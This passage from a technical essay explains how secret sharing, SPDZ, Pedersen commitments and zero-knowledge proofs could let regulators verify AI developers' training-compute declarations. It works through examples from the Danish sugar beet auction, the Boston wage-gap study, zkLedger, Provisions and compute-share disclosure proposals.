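Both methods make the total public. A regulator that only needs to know whether the total exceeds a limit should receive only a yes or no, so the servers have to keep the total in shares and compare it with the limit in that form.

The servers can add secret-shared numbers, or multiply them by public constants, without communicating. Multiplying two secret-shared numbers together is harder because the product of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y₁ + y₂ + y₃ contains terms such as x₁y₂, and no single server holds both factors. Weighted sums with secret weights have the same problem.

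The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of three shared numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random, c = ab, and nobody knows any of them. To multiply x and y, the servers open the differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b. Because a and b are random, the differences reveal nothing about x and y. Since x = a + ε and y = b + δ,

xy = c + εb + δa + εδ.

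Every value on the right is either public or already in shares, and no two hidden numbers have to be multiplied, so each server can compute its share of xy alone. Suppose the servers want the product of Alder's 2 and Birch's 3, and the triple is 7, 5 and 2 (7 × 5 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11). They open ε = 2 − 7, which is 6 modulo 11, and δ = 3 − 5, which is 9. The formula gives 2 + 6 × 5 + 9 × 7 + 6 × 9 = 149, which is 6 modulo 11, the product of 2 and 3. Each multiplication uses up one triple, but the servers can prepare the triples days in advance, before anyone has an input.

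A comparison takes many such multiplications, because it depends on the binary digits of the numbers and the servers don't have shares of the digits. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues built a comparison method for an auction and describe it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* For example, suppose the servers want to know whether the total of 9 has reached a limit of 8. They now use a prime much larger than 11 so that nothing wraps around, and the numbers they compare are all below 16.

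The servers compute shares of 16 + 9 − 8 = 17. In binary, this number has a 1 in the sixteens place exactly when the total is at least the limit; a total of 7 would have given 15, which has a 0 there. To find that digit, the servers generate a random number one shared digit at a time, say 86, and open 128 + 17 − 86 = 59. The random number must come from a far larger range than in this example, so that the opened value reveals practically nothing about the 17.

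The digits of 59 are now public, and the servers hold shares of the digits of 86. The two numbers add up to 145, which is 128 + 17, so the sixteens digit of their sum is the answer. That digit depends on the sixteens digits of 59 and 86, which are both 1, and on the carry from the four lower places. In binary, 59 ends in 1011 and 86 ends in 0110. The carry equals the digit in the highest of these four places where the two numbers agree, or 0 if they agree in none. Here they agree in the twos place, where both have a 1, so the carry is 1. Adding 1 + 1 + 1 leaves a 1 in the sixteens place, so the total has reached the limit. The servers do all of this on shares and open only the sixteens digit of the sum.

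For 32-bit numbers, the method of Bogetoft and colleagues needs fewer than 20 rounds of messages, or fewer than 10 with a further trick. An earlier method needed more than 100. The number of rounds matters when the servers are far apart, because each round takes at least as long as a message takes to travel between them.

### How many servers may cheat

So far, every server has followed the instructions. A malicious server 3 could publish 6 where its true sum is 7, and everybody would accept a total of 8. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced the best-known defense, a protocol called SPDZ after its designers' initials, in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*. SPDZ keeps the inputs secret and prevents honest parties from accepting a false result even if an attacker controls all the servers but one.

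SPDZ attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key, to every shared number. The servers hold shares of a random key α that none of them knows, and for every shared number a, they also hold shares of its MAC, αa. If α is 4, the MAC of the total 9 is 36, which is 3 modulo 11. Server 3 can lower the total to 8 by changing its share, but the MAC must then be 32, which is 10 modulo 11, so server 3 must also subtract exactly α from its share of the MAC. Because it doesn't know α, it has to guess, and it succeeds one time in 11 here and about one time in 10^19 when the modulus is a 64-bit prime.

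Checking a MAC requires the key, but anyone who knows the key can forge MACs. SPDZ therefore postpones the check to the end. The servers combine all the opened values into one random weighted sum, commit to their shares of its MAC, and only then open the key α, so a cheating server learns it too late to forge a MAC. A corrupted server could also have introduced an error into a triple's product c, so in the original protocol the servers check each triple against a second one, which they then discard.

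Most of the time goes into producing the triples. Damgård and colleagues ran SPDZ on three machines on a local network and measured about 13 milliseconds to prepare for each 64-bit multiplication and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out. Comparing two 64-bit numbers by the method above takes roughly 400 multiplications, or about five seconds of preparation and 0.02 seconds once the inputs arrive. *Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness*, by Veldhuizen, Spini and colleagues, reports that MASCOT, a later way of producing triples, is up to a hundred times faster. Speed therefore isn't an obstacle when the parties have only a handful of compute figures to process.

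Secrecy in SPDZ is weaker than in a Pedersen commitment, because no protocol can be secure against unlimited computing power when half or more of the parties may be corrupt. SPDZ depends on the encryption that the servers use to prepare the triples, so someone who recorded the encrypted messages and broke the encryption decades later could recover the inputs.

SPDZ offers only security with abort, meaning the honest parties get either the correct result or none. A single cheating server can force an abort without being identified. Veldhuizen and colleagues point out that the cheating server can also learn the result while denying it to everyone else. At the final step, it can wait until the others have opened their shares, combine them with its own, and then send the others an incorrect value. A developer running one of the servers could therefore see the result and sabotage the audit whenever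 the result is unwelcome.

With identifiable abort, the protocol can still fail, but the honest parties learn who is to blame, and a regulator could then treat sabotage as a failure to report. Damgård and colleagues knew that this was possible, but not how to do it without the work growing faster than the number of parties. Spini and Fehr's version computes as fast as ordinary SPDZ when nobody cheats, but the honest parties may not all identify the same cheater, which would be awkward in an enforcement case.

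Fairness means that either everyone gets the result or nobody does. In general, no protocol can guarantee it once half of the parties are corrupt. Veldhuizen and colleagues add it to SPDZ for cases in which fewer than half are. The servers first compute the result plus a random mask b, so a server that sees this sum early learns nothing. They hold b in Shamir shares with a threshold of half the servers, rounded up, so a corrupt minority can neither recover b alone nor stop the honest majority from recovering it. In most applications, this adds negligible overhead to SPDZ. If half or more of the servers are corrupt, the ordinary SPDZ guarantees still apply.

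Guaranteed output is stronger still, because corrupt servers can't block the result. It unavoidably weakens secrecy, because if the remaining servers can finish after some have dropped out, they could also collude to read the inputs. Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, in *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, express the trade-off using the threshold t of a Shamir scheme with n servers. Up to n − t malicious servers can't block the result, and up to t − 1 can't learn the inputs. With six servers and a threshold of four, the audit can finish despite two malicious servers, and three colluding servers can't learn the inputs. No protocol that uses secret sharing can combine guaranteed output with SPDZ's protection against n − 1 corrupt servers.

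| Setting | Corrupt servers allowed, out of n | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest, honest majority | Fewer than n/2, all following the protocol | Inputs stay secret | Very little, but one false message can spoil the result |
| Security with abort (SPDZ) | Up to n − 1, malicious | Inputs stay secret, and no honest party accepts a false result | Preparing the triples; one cheat can stop the run and keep the result |
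| Identifiable abort | Up to n − 1, malicious | The same, and the honest parties learn who cheated | A more complex protocol; a cheat can still stop the run |
| Fairness | Fewer than n/2, malicious | Everyone gets the result or nobody does | Little on top of SPDZ |
| Guaranteed output | Up to n − t saboteurs, and up to t − 1 for secrecy | The result always arrives | A lower collusion limit |

Protocols with covert security require less computation, but honest parties catch a cheat only with some fixed probability. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, consider protocols that also produce a certificate of the cheating, which outsiders can check. Even a 50% chance of being caught, with proof a regulator would accept, might deter a company with a large business to lose.

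### Letting outsiders check the result

With ordinary SPDZ, only the people who run a server can be confident that the result is correct, because each of them knows that at least one server, their own, is honest. The public and any regulator without a server have to take the result on trust. Baum, Damgård and Orlandi (2014) solved this problem in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* by combining SPDZ with Pedersen commitments.

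Each developer publishes the commitment to its figure x, then splits x and the random value r into shares for the servers. The servers do the same calculation on both sets of shares. In the example, Alder, Birch and Cedar split their random values as follows.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's r | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Birch's r | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Cedar's r | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
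| Server's sum | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The servers publish the total, 9, together with the combined random value, 5. Anyone can check that this pair opens the product of the three published commitments, which is also 9. If the servers had announced a total of 8 with the same random value, the check would have given 16 instead of 9, showing everyone that the total was false. In a group of realistic size, the servers could make a false total pass only by breaking the commitment's binding property.

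Multiplications are also open to inspection. The servers publish commitments to each triple as well, which we can call A, B and C, and they open ε and δ with the matching random values. An outsider can then compute

C · B^ε · A^δ · g^(εδ),

which is a commitment to xy, by the same formula that the servers used on their shares. Step by step, the outsider can follow the whole computation on commitments and compare the end of it with the published result. This works only if c really equals ab in every triple, so the public record needs evidence of that too.

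The check holds even if every server is corrupt. Baum and colleagues put the complexity of the computation itself at about twice that of SPDZ, as one would expect when each server handles r alongside x. The check protects correctness but not secrecy. If all three servers collude, they can add up Alder's shares and read its figure, and no outsider would notice, because the published total would still be right. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as graceful degradation. When more servers collude than the protocol tolerates, confidentiality and the guarantee of a result are lost, but integrity remains, meaning that the servers applied the right function to the committed inputs.

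With a public audit, a regulator could accept a total even if it trusts none of the servers. The audit doesn't protect a developer's secrets, so the developer still has to find at least one server operator that won't collude with all the others.

For a plain total, the audit takes only one multiplication per commitment and a final check. For a comparison or a longer computation, the auditor in the original scheme has to go through the entire record of the protocol. Later schemes replace the record with a short zero-knowledge proof that the servers produce together. An early one, by Veeningen, needed a new trusted setup for every program, so fixing a bug meant repeating the ceremony that generates the secret randomness. The scheme by Kanjalkar and colleagues needs only one setup for all programs up to a certain size. In their test, 32 servers took 678 seconds to produce a proof of about 1.5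 kilobytes for a computation of over a million constraints (elementary equations that the proof has to cover), and an auditor checked it in less than 40 milliseconds. In a simulated auction with 125 bidders, the proof took about 20 seconds out of a total of four minutes, adding about 10% to the running time of MPC without an audit.

Even a single setup carries a trapdoor risk, which Pedersen commitments avoid when the generator h is derived by hashing. If an auditor only needs to know whether a sum stays under a threshold, the record they would have to read is short, and the original scheme looks adequate.

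A failed audit in the scheme of Baum and colleagues shows that something went wrong, but not who did it, because the developers' commitments fix the inputs and the total but not the shares each server should have held. Adding commitments to the individual shares solves this. Alder would publish a commitment to each pair of shares that it sends out, here 6, 2 and 12. Their product is 144, which leaves a remainder of 6, the commitment to Alder's own figure. Server 3 received the shares 8 and 3, and it can confirm that 2^8 × 3^3 leaves a remainder of 12. Before the computation starts, these checks therefore identify a developer that sent inconsistent shares.

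The same commitments can be used to identify a cheating server. Multiplying server 3's three commitments gives 8, so everyone can check the sums it publishes. If it announces 6 and 5 when the true sums are 7 and 5, the check gives 4 instead of 8, which shows that server 3 cheated. *Committed MPC*, by Frederiksen, Pinkas and Yanai, uses commitments to shares among the parties themselves instead of SPDZ's MACs. Rivinius and colleagues post such commitments on a public bulletin board, so that even outsiders can identify the cheats if all the servers are malicious. They credit an earlier protocol by Cunningham and others, which uses Pedersen commitments, as the first to do this efficiently. Their version uses lattice-based commitments, which they expect to resist quantum computers, and adds guaranteed output.

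Guaranteed output is still useful when everyone knows who the cheat is. The others could expel the cheat and start again, but Rivinius and colleagues list several drawbacks to this. With n servers, a series of saboteurs could force up to about n restarts, each with new triples, and the people who supplied the inputs would have to submit them again. In an auction, bidders who had seen the first result could also change their bids. An AI developer that had seen an aborted total could likewise change any figure it had not yet committed to, which is a good reason to require all commitments before the servers start.

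### Sugar beets in Denmark

The first large practical use of MPC was a January 2008 auction of contracts to grow sugar beets in Denmark. Farmers held these contracts with Danisco, the country's only sugar beet processor. When the EU cut its support for sugar beets, many farmers wanted to sell their contracts to others who could produce more cheaply, so the industry needed a national market for the contracts.

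A bid would have shown Danisco how productive a farm was, and Danisco could have used that in negotiating the next contracts. Danisco administered the contracts, some of which secured farmers' debts to it, and would not accept an auction without its involvement. A consultancy could have acted as a neutral auctioneer, but this would have been expensive, and the parties would still have had to agree on its security policy.

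Bogetoft and colleagues therefore replaced the auctioneer with three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association DKS, and the researchers' project. The servers used Shamir sharing with a threshold of two, so any two of them could have combined their shares to read the bids. Semi-honest security, which assumes that every party follows the protocol, was enough because none of the three operators suspected the others of sabotage. They wanted no single party to hold the data or be responsible for it.

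Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The servers added up supply and demand at every price, which they could do without communicating with each other. To find the price at which the two met, they compared supply with demand at the middle price, discarded the half of the price range that couldn't contain the answer, and repeated this about 12 times. Revealing the result of each comparison was harmless, because anyone could work it out from the final price.

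The auction had 1,229 bidders, whose bids contained about 9 million numbers in total. On 14 January 2008, a representative of each organization started the computation by inserting a USB stick with a secret key into a laptop. The computation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News, and about 25,000 tons of production rights were traded. In tests with random bids, decrypting the shares took longer than the comparisons when there were 500 or more bidders. In a survey, 78% of the responding farmers said the confidentiality of their bids was important to them. The auction ran every year until 2015, according to Partisia, a company that sells MPC.

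This design only partly carries over to AI. Danisco and the growers had opposing interests, so the farmers had good reason to believe that the two would not pool their shares. An AI audit could look for server operators with a similar rivalry. But bidders in the Danish auction had little to gain from sabotaging it, and the designers decided against adding protection from malicious bidders. A developer close to a legal threshold has much more to gain from cheating.

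### Wages in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, wanted to use real payroll data to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Employers supported the idea but feared lawsuits if their figures got out. Outside organizations that might have held the data feared lawsuits too, according to a case study for the Open Data Institute in *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024).

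*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol built at Boston University that uses additive sharing with two shares. An employer's web browser adds a huge random mask to each payroll total and sends the masked figure to the university's server, along with a copy of the mask encrypted with the Boston Women's Workforce Council's public key. The server adds up the masked figures, the council decrypts and adds up the masks, and subtracting the sum of the masks from the sum of the masked figures gives the true total. The server releases no total until at least five employers have contributed, because a total over very few inputs reveals too much.

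The collusion limit is one, because the university and the council could together uncover every employer's data. Lapets and colleagues argue that neither has a reason to, as both depend on their reputations and would be liable under privacy law. Even so, some employers insisted on a non-disclosure agreement for data that was meaningless to its recipient. Lapets and colleagues suggest that a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would protect contributors better. An AI audit could easily adopt such an agreement to penalize collusion, which the protocol can't prevent.

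According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, the project took two years from conception to deployment, mostly because the researchers had to explain the method to employers and adapt it for people who work with spreadsheets. The computation itself needed few resources. The semi-honest protocol helped because business leaders could understand it. The council had to choose all its questions before a session began because it couldn't change them later.

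About 40 employers took part in the study in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. By 2021, it covered 134 companies with 156,000 employees and $17.4 billion in annual wages, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. Participation is voluntary and has fallen since. The 2025 round used 125,000 employee records from 101 organizations, about 11% of the area's employees. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that this round found a gender wage gap of 12 cents on the dollar, down from 21 cents in 2023.

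Nobody in this system can check whether an employer entered its payroll correctly. Lapets and colleagues note that one malformed entry makes the whole total useless, and that MPC makes such errors hard to find afterwards because nobody sees the individual entries. Their web page warns users about implausible numbers, and employers can resubmit until the session closes. These measures are enough for honest mistakes but would not stop a contributor who wanted to mislead.

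Massachusetts has since chosen Boston University to extend the method to the whole state. Under a pay transparency law, employers with 100 or more workers must file wage data, which the state will publish only in aggregate. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes a design in which the university's server receives the masked totals and an independent third party receives the masks, adds them up and passes on only their sum. This use of MPC in a compulsory government filing is much closer to what an AI regulator would need than a voluntary survey is. But payroll also shows up in tax returns and bank transfers, so an official who doubted an employer's filing could compare it with those records.

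## Checking a declaration of training compute

A compute figure is harder to check than a payroll because there is little to compare it with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on what companies report, and that none has an independent technical way to check it. Committed figures could fill part of this gap, but the developer and the regulator must first agree on what to count.

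### What counts, and two ways to count it

In the EU, the counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 pieces of synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it distills into a smaller one.

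Under the exception for parent models, a smaller model's total would include none of the operations used to train its parent, which might number 10^26. Experts also disagree about what belongs in the count. A 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre argued for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, though it acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals mention synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that such ambiguities create loopholes. Cryptography can't close them, because a developer can commit to a total with or without the disputed compute.

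The annex describes two methods of estimating compute. The first works from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P covers only the active ones.

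The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed, and U the utilization, or the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to try both formulas. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the first formula's result for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, at 38% to 43% of peak speed. The model's card, which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives a training time of 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days for 16,384 chips. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers.

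| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count by the Joint Research Centre study | Adds the extra work for long texts | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilization | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilization | The same, with 0.5 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The last row uses the utilization that the European Commission assumes in its worked examples. At 41% utilization, the chip-hours give a compute estimate 18% higher than the formula's. Hardware failures explain little of this difference, since the Joint Research Centre study estimates that they lowered utilization by about 1%. Some of the hours may have gone to work outside the main training run.

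All four results are well above 10^25, so the choice of method doesn't affect Llama's legal status, but it can matter for a model near the threshold. Providers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. If the true figure is 30% higher than the 8 × 10^24 in our example, the developer has used 1.04 × 10^25 operations and is over the threshold, even though it followed the rules for estimating.

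The Joint Research Centre study favors the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, covers any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to disclose the model's design or the size of its dataset. The study recommends aggregated records over logs for every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. The records still need to include the number format. The Commission counts all operations equally, so an hour on an H100 can count for twice as much compute with 8-bit numbers (1,979 trillion operations a second) as with 16-bit numbers.

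### One developer's audit

Suppose that the developer's 8 × 10^24 operations came from three jobs on H100s.

| Job | Chip-hours | Peak operations per chip-hour | Utilization | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, 16-bit | 4.5 million | 3.56 × 10^18 | 40% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data, 8-bit | 0.5 million | 7.12 × 10^18 | 20% | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, 16-bit | 0.8 million | 3.56 × 10^18 | 30% | 0.9 × 10^24 |
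| Total | 5.8 million | | | 8.0 × 10^24 |

Before training starts, the regulator publishes the peak operations per chip-hour for every type of chip and number format. These figures are the public weights, and the developer keeps the rest of the table secret.

As each job ends, the developer commits to the job's chip-hours and utilization and posts the commitments in an append-only log. Each entry includes a hash of the one before. Anyone who deletes or changes an entry therefore has to change every later hash, and an outsider who has kept a recent hash will notice. The developer has to post promptly, because if it could wait until the end of the year, it would know exactly which jobs to leave out to stay under the threshold.

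If the regulator applied a flat utilization of 50% to everyone, it could itself compute the weighted sum from the commitments. But this would put the developer's total at 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. The developer would rather use its real utilization without revealing it, so it has to prove a product of two hidden numbers for each job.

Proving a single product is fairly easy. Let A be the commitment to the hours x, and B the commitment to the utilization u. The developer picks a new random value s and computes A^u × h^s, which is a commitment to xu. It then proves in zero knowledge that the exponent u is the number B commits to. In the toy group from earlier, A = 6 commits to 2 with the random value 5, and B = 4 commits to 3. With s = 2, the new commitment is 6^3 × 3^2, which leaves a remainder of 12. It opens to 2 × 3 = 6 with the random value 5 × 3 + 2 = 17, which wraps around to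 6. This opening is correct because 2^6 × 3^6 also leaves a remainder of 12.

The regulator weights these products by chip and combines them into one commitment to the total. The developer supplies a range proof that the total is below 10^25. It must also supply range proofs for the individual entries to show that no job has negative hours or a utilization above 100%. A cautious regulator could allow for the 30% margin by lowering the limit to 7.7 × 10^24. This developer couldn't prove that its total is below that lower limit.

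None of this requires MPC, because the developer knows every input and can compute the total alone. It only has to prove to others that it did so correctly. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento can check the same proof without learning anything more.

The developer can also commit to its parameter count P and token count D and prove the product 6PD in the same way. The Joint Research Centre study recommends comparing the results of the two methods, and with commitments the regulator can do this without seeing either result. If A is the hardware total and B is the formula total, the developer can show that neither is more than 30% above the other by proving that 13A − 10B and 13B − 10A are both at least zero. For Llama, in units of 10^25, A is 4.5 and B is 3.8, which gives 20.5 and 4.4, so Meta would pass. With the assumed utilization of 50%, A would be 5.5 and the second value would be −5.6,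 so no valid proof would exist. This check would catch a careless estimate, but a dishonest developer could choose two false totals that agree.

### A log without gaps

A log with one entry per job reveals how many jobs the developer ran, and it doesn't show whether the developer has left any out. *zkLedger* (Narula, Vasquez and Virza) deals with both problems in a system for auditing banks.

Their ledger has a column for every bank and a row for every transaction. Each row contains a Pedersen commitment for every bank, including those that took no part, so nobody outside the transaction can tell which banks were involved. If Alder sends 2 units to Birch and nothing to Cedar, the row contains commitments to −2, 2 and 0. The sender chooses random values that add up to zero, so that the commitments in the row multiply to 1 if the transaction neither creates nor destroys money. In the toy group,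 the random values could be 4, 3 and 4, since their sum, 11, counts as zero. The commitments are then 3, 16 and 12, and their product, 576, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

To find out how much a bank holds, the auditor multiplies all the commitments in the bank's column and asks the bank to prove the total that the product commits to. The bank can't leave out a transaction because every row has an entry for that bank, a property Narula and colleagues call completeness. In their tests, an auditor who kept running products could check a measure of market concentration on a ledger of 100,000 transactions in less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for an auditor who had to compute the products from the beginning.

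An AI developer's log could have a column for each model and one for work that doesn't count toward any threshold, such as serving customers. The developer would add a row every day for each combination of chip type and number format, entering commitments to zero where nothing ran. A missing row would be obvious, and the zeros would hide the number and timing of the jobs. With ten combinations and five columns, a year of entries would take up about 600 kilobytes. If the developer built a model on an earlier one, the regulator would combine the two columns.

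A cloud company could also fill in the log in the developer's place. The developer would then have to prove statements about commitments whose random values it might not know. zkLedger also solves this problem. Each bank has a secret key k and a public key h^k. A bank that writes an entry g^v h^r for another bank must add a token, the other bank's public key raised to the power r. To prove that its column adds up to V, the audited bank divides the column's product by g^V. This leaves h^R, where R is the sum of the random values. The product of the tokens is h^R raised to the power k. The bank then proves that raising h to the power k gives its public key and that raising h^R to the same power gives the product of the tokens, which it can do without knowing R.

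Completeness is a stronger guarantee for banks than it would be for AI developers. A bank can't transfer a digital asset outside the ledger if the asset exists only there, whereas a chip can run without being logged. A developer's log may therefore have no gaps and still be false.

### Totals that no single party knows

A developer that rents chips from three cloud companies can log all the hours itself and prove the total alone. MPC becomes useful when the regulator wants the figures to come from the cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) finds that these companies could probably use the billing and usage data they already hold to work out how much compute a customer has used. But if three companies each supply a customer with 4 × 10^25 operations, each sees less than half of a 10^26 limit, although the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds it.

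The simplest solution is for the companies to send their records to the regulator, which can add up the figures. They may refuse, since the regulator would hold the whole industry's customer list. MPC would let them add the three figures without revealing them, as Alder, Birch and Cedar did, but first they have to find out whether they share a customer without showing each other their lists. Hashing the names wouldn't hide them, because company names are as easy to guess as compute figures.

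One solution is to give each customer a pseudonym that no cloud company can compute alone. The companies agree on a public rule that maps a customer's registration number to a group element, and each picks a secret exponent. Suppose the number maps to 4 in the toy group, and the exponents are 3, 5 and 7. The first company computes 4^3 and gets 18, the second computes 18^5 and gets 3, and the third computes 3^7 and gets 2, the customer's pseudonym. If the second company starts instead, followed by the third and the first, the results are 12, 16 and 2. The order of the exponents doesn't matter, so the same customer always gets the same pseudonym.

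Each company shuffles the lists it receives before passing them on, and the last one sends the pseudonyms to the MPC servers, along with encrypted shares of the compute figures. The servers add up the figures under each pseudonym, compare the total with 10^26, and reveal only the yes-or-no result. The process also reveals to the servers how many cloud companies each unnamed customer uses.

The servers can avoid even this leak by comparing secret-shared registration numbers directly, though this takes more work. With 50 large customers at each of the three companies, there are 7,500 pairs to compare. The original SPDZ protocol would need about five seconds of preparation per comparison, or some ten hours in total, and the faster MASCOT might need six minutes. The companies could leave out customers with fewer than 10^24 operations, since such a customer would need more than 100 suppliers to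 reach the limit.

Identifying the customers may be harder than the cryptography. A developer that rents chips through subsidiaries will have several registration numbers, so the cloud companies need to know who owns their customers. Ansari considers these checks technically straightforward for one provider but difficult to coordinate across many. A "yes" also doesn't prove a violation, because the customer may have trained three separate models. To settle that, the regulator would have to check the developer's own log.

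An industry-wide cap on training compute doesn't require matching customers. Each developer commits to its total, and the servers compare the sum with the cap. But if the sum exceeds the cap, nobody knows who has to cut back. A regulator would probably divide the cap into quotas, and each developer could then prove on its own, without MPC, that it is within its quota.

The same is true of a treaty that sets a limit for each country. MPC would be more useful for a limit on the combined total, because states may not want to show each other how much computing power they have. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that can be verified now or in the near future. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the custodians of AI chips report their computation to both a national agency and an international office.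 With MPC, the international office could learn whether the combined total is within the limit without seeing any country's figure.

### The same chips in two sets of books

A total across several firms may also be wrong because two firms counted the same chips. Bitcoin exchanges, which hold bitcoin for their customers, can cheat in a similar way by counting the same bitcoin. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) introduces a method for an exchange to prove that it can repay its customers without revealing how much it holds.

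The exchange makes one commitment to the total bitcoin it controls and a separate commitment to each customer's balance. Multiplying the customers' commitments together gives a commitment to the exchange's total debts. The exchange divides the first commitment by this product and proves that the result is a commitment to zero. If it holds more than it owes, it also commits to the surplus, includes that commitment in the calculation, and adds a range proof that the surplus isn't negative.

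Each customer can check that the exchange has included their correct balance. If the exchange has left out 100 accounts and a random 5% of customers check, the chance that nobody notices is about 0.6%. An AI developer's customers could similarly compare their bills with the developer's usage log, if the developer must commit to each customer's usage separately. This could reveal training disguised as customer service, because the developer would have to log more usage than its customers really had.

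Two exchanges can cheat by sharing the secret keys to their bitcoin and both counting the same coins. Dagher and colleagues offer an optional extension that detects this. An exchange also publishes a tag w^x for every secret key x it uses, where w is another generator whose discrete logarithm nobody knows. The tags don't reveal which coins the exchange holds, but the same key always produces the same tag, so an auditor can see when two exchanges have used it. All exchanges must run the proof for the same moment, because otherwise they could move the coins to a new key in between. The tags also reveal how many bitcoin addresses each exchange controls.

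If every AI chip had its own secret key, two firms that share a cluster could publish such tags for each hour, and an auditor would notice any chip that both had counted. However, a developer close to a compute threshold has an incentive to leave chips out rather than count them twice, and each firm could attribute the work to the other. The auditor therefore also has to check that every chip's tag appears in at least one firm's list, which requires a register of all the chips. Bitcoin's blockchain is such a register for coins, since it publicly records every one.

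### Published shares of compute

Companies have more incentive to double count when a rule limits the share of their compute that may go to one purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in work on more capable models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had earlier suggested that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running models they have already trained).

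Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company logs all its workloads with their chip-hours, chip type, user and details such as the code and datasets behind each research job. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate work that improves capabilities from other work. The company publishes the share of compute used for each, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor checks the figures. In one example, capabilities research takes up 64% of compute, and another 2% goes to serving customers whose data the company then trains on. In an example with pacing, capabilities work takes up 20% and serving customers takes up 51%.

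| Step | What committed figures can do | What needs judgment or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Log the workloads | Fix the hours and labels as each job ends | Whether the log covers every chip |
| Convert to a common unit | Apply public weights to hidden hours | Which weights are fair |
| Classify the workloads | Stop the company from changing a label later | Whether the label is right |
| Estimate idle compute | Subtract logged hours from committed capacity | Whether the remaining chips were really idle |
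| Publish the shares | Prove a share, or that it is below a limit | Nothing further |
| Sample projects for description | Prove that the company didn't choose the sample | Whether the descriptions are accurate |

A company can prove that capabilities work takes up no more than a given share of its compute without revealing any amounts. If K is its capabilities compute and S is its total compute, it can show that K is at most 20% of S by proving that S − 5K isn't negative. The coefficients are public, so one range proof is enough. But a company that spends 66 of its 100 units on capabilities work could also lower that share to 20% by claiming 230 units of another firm's customer service as its own, since 66 is 20% of 330. Tags like those in Provisions would expose this if both firms disclosed the same chips.

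Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe a number of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Commitments would keep the company from influencing the draw. The jobs in the log cover successive stretches of the hidden total, so a public random number can pick a point in it, such as 37% of the way along. The company then uses two range proofs to show which job covers that point. If 10% of the compute labeled non-capabilities went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled job.

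An auditor still has to recognize a mislabeled job. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. If a company filters dangerous chemistry out of its training data and the new dataset also makes the model better at other subjects, two careful reviewers could disagree about how to label the job. Dean and Larsen count misclassification and the use of outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because both can happen without explicit deception. Commitments alone would do little against either attack. They don't consider their basic scheme robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure.

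## Whether the committed compute figures are true

Commitments and MPC work just as well on false inputs as on true ones. If Alder has used 5 units of compute but enters 2, the public audit will confirm a total of 9, although the true total is 12. To find the error, someone has to compare Alder's entry with evidence that Alder didn't produce.

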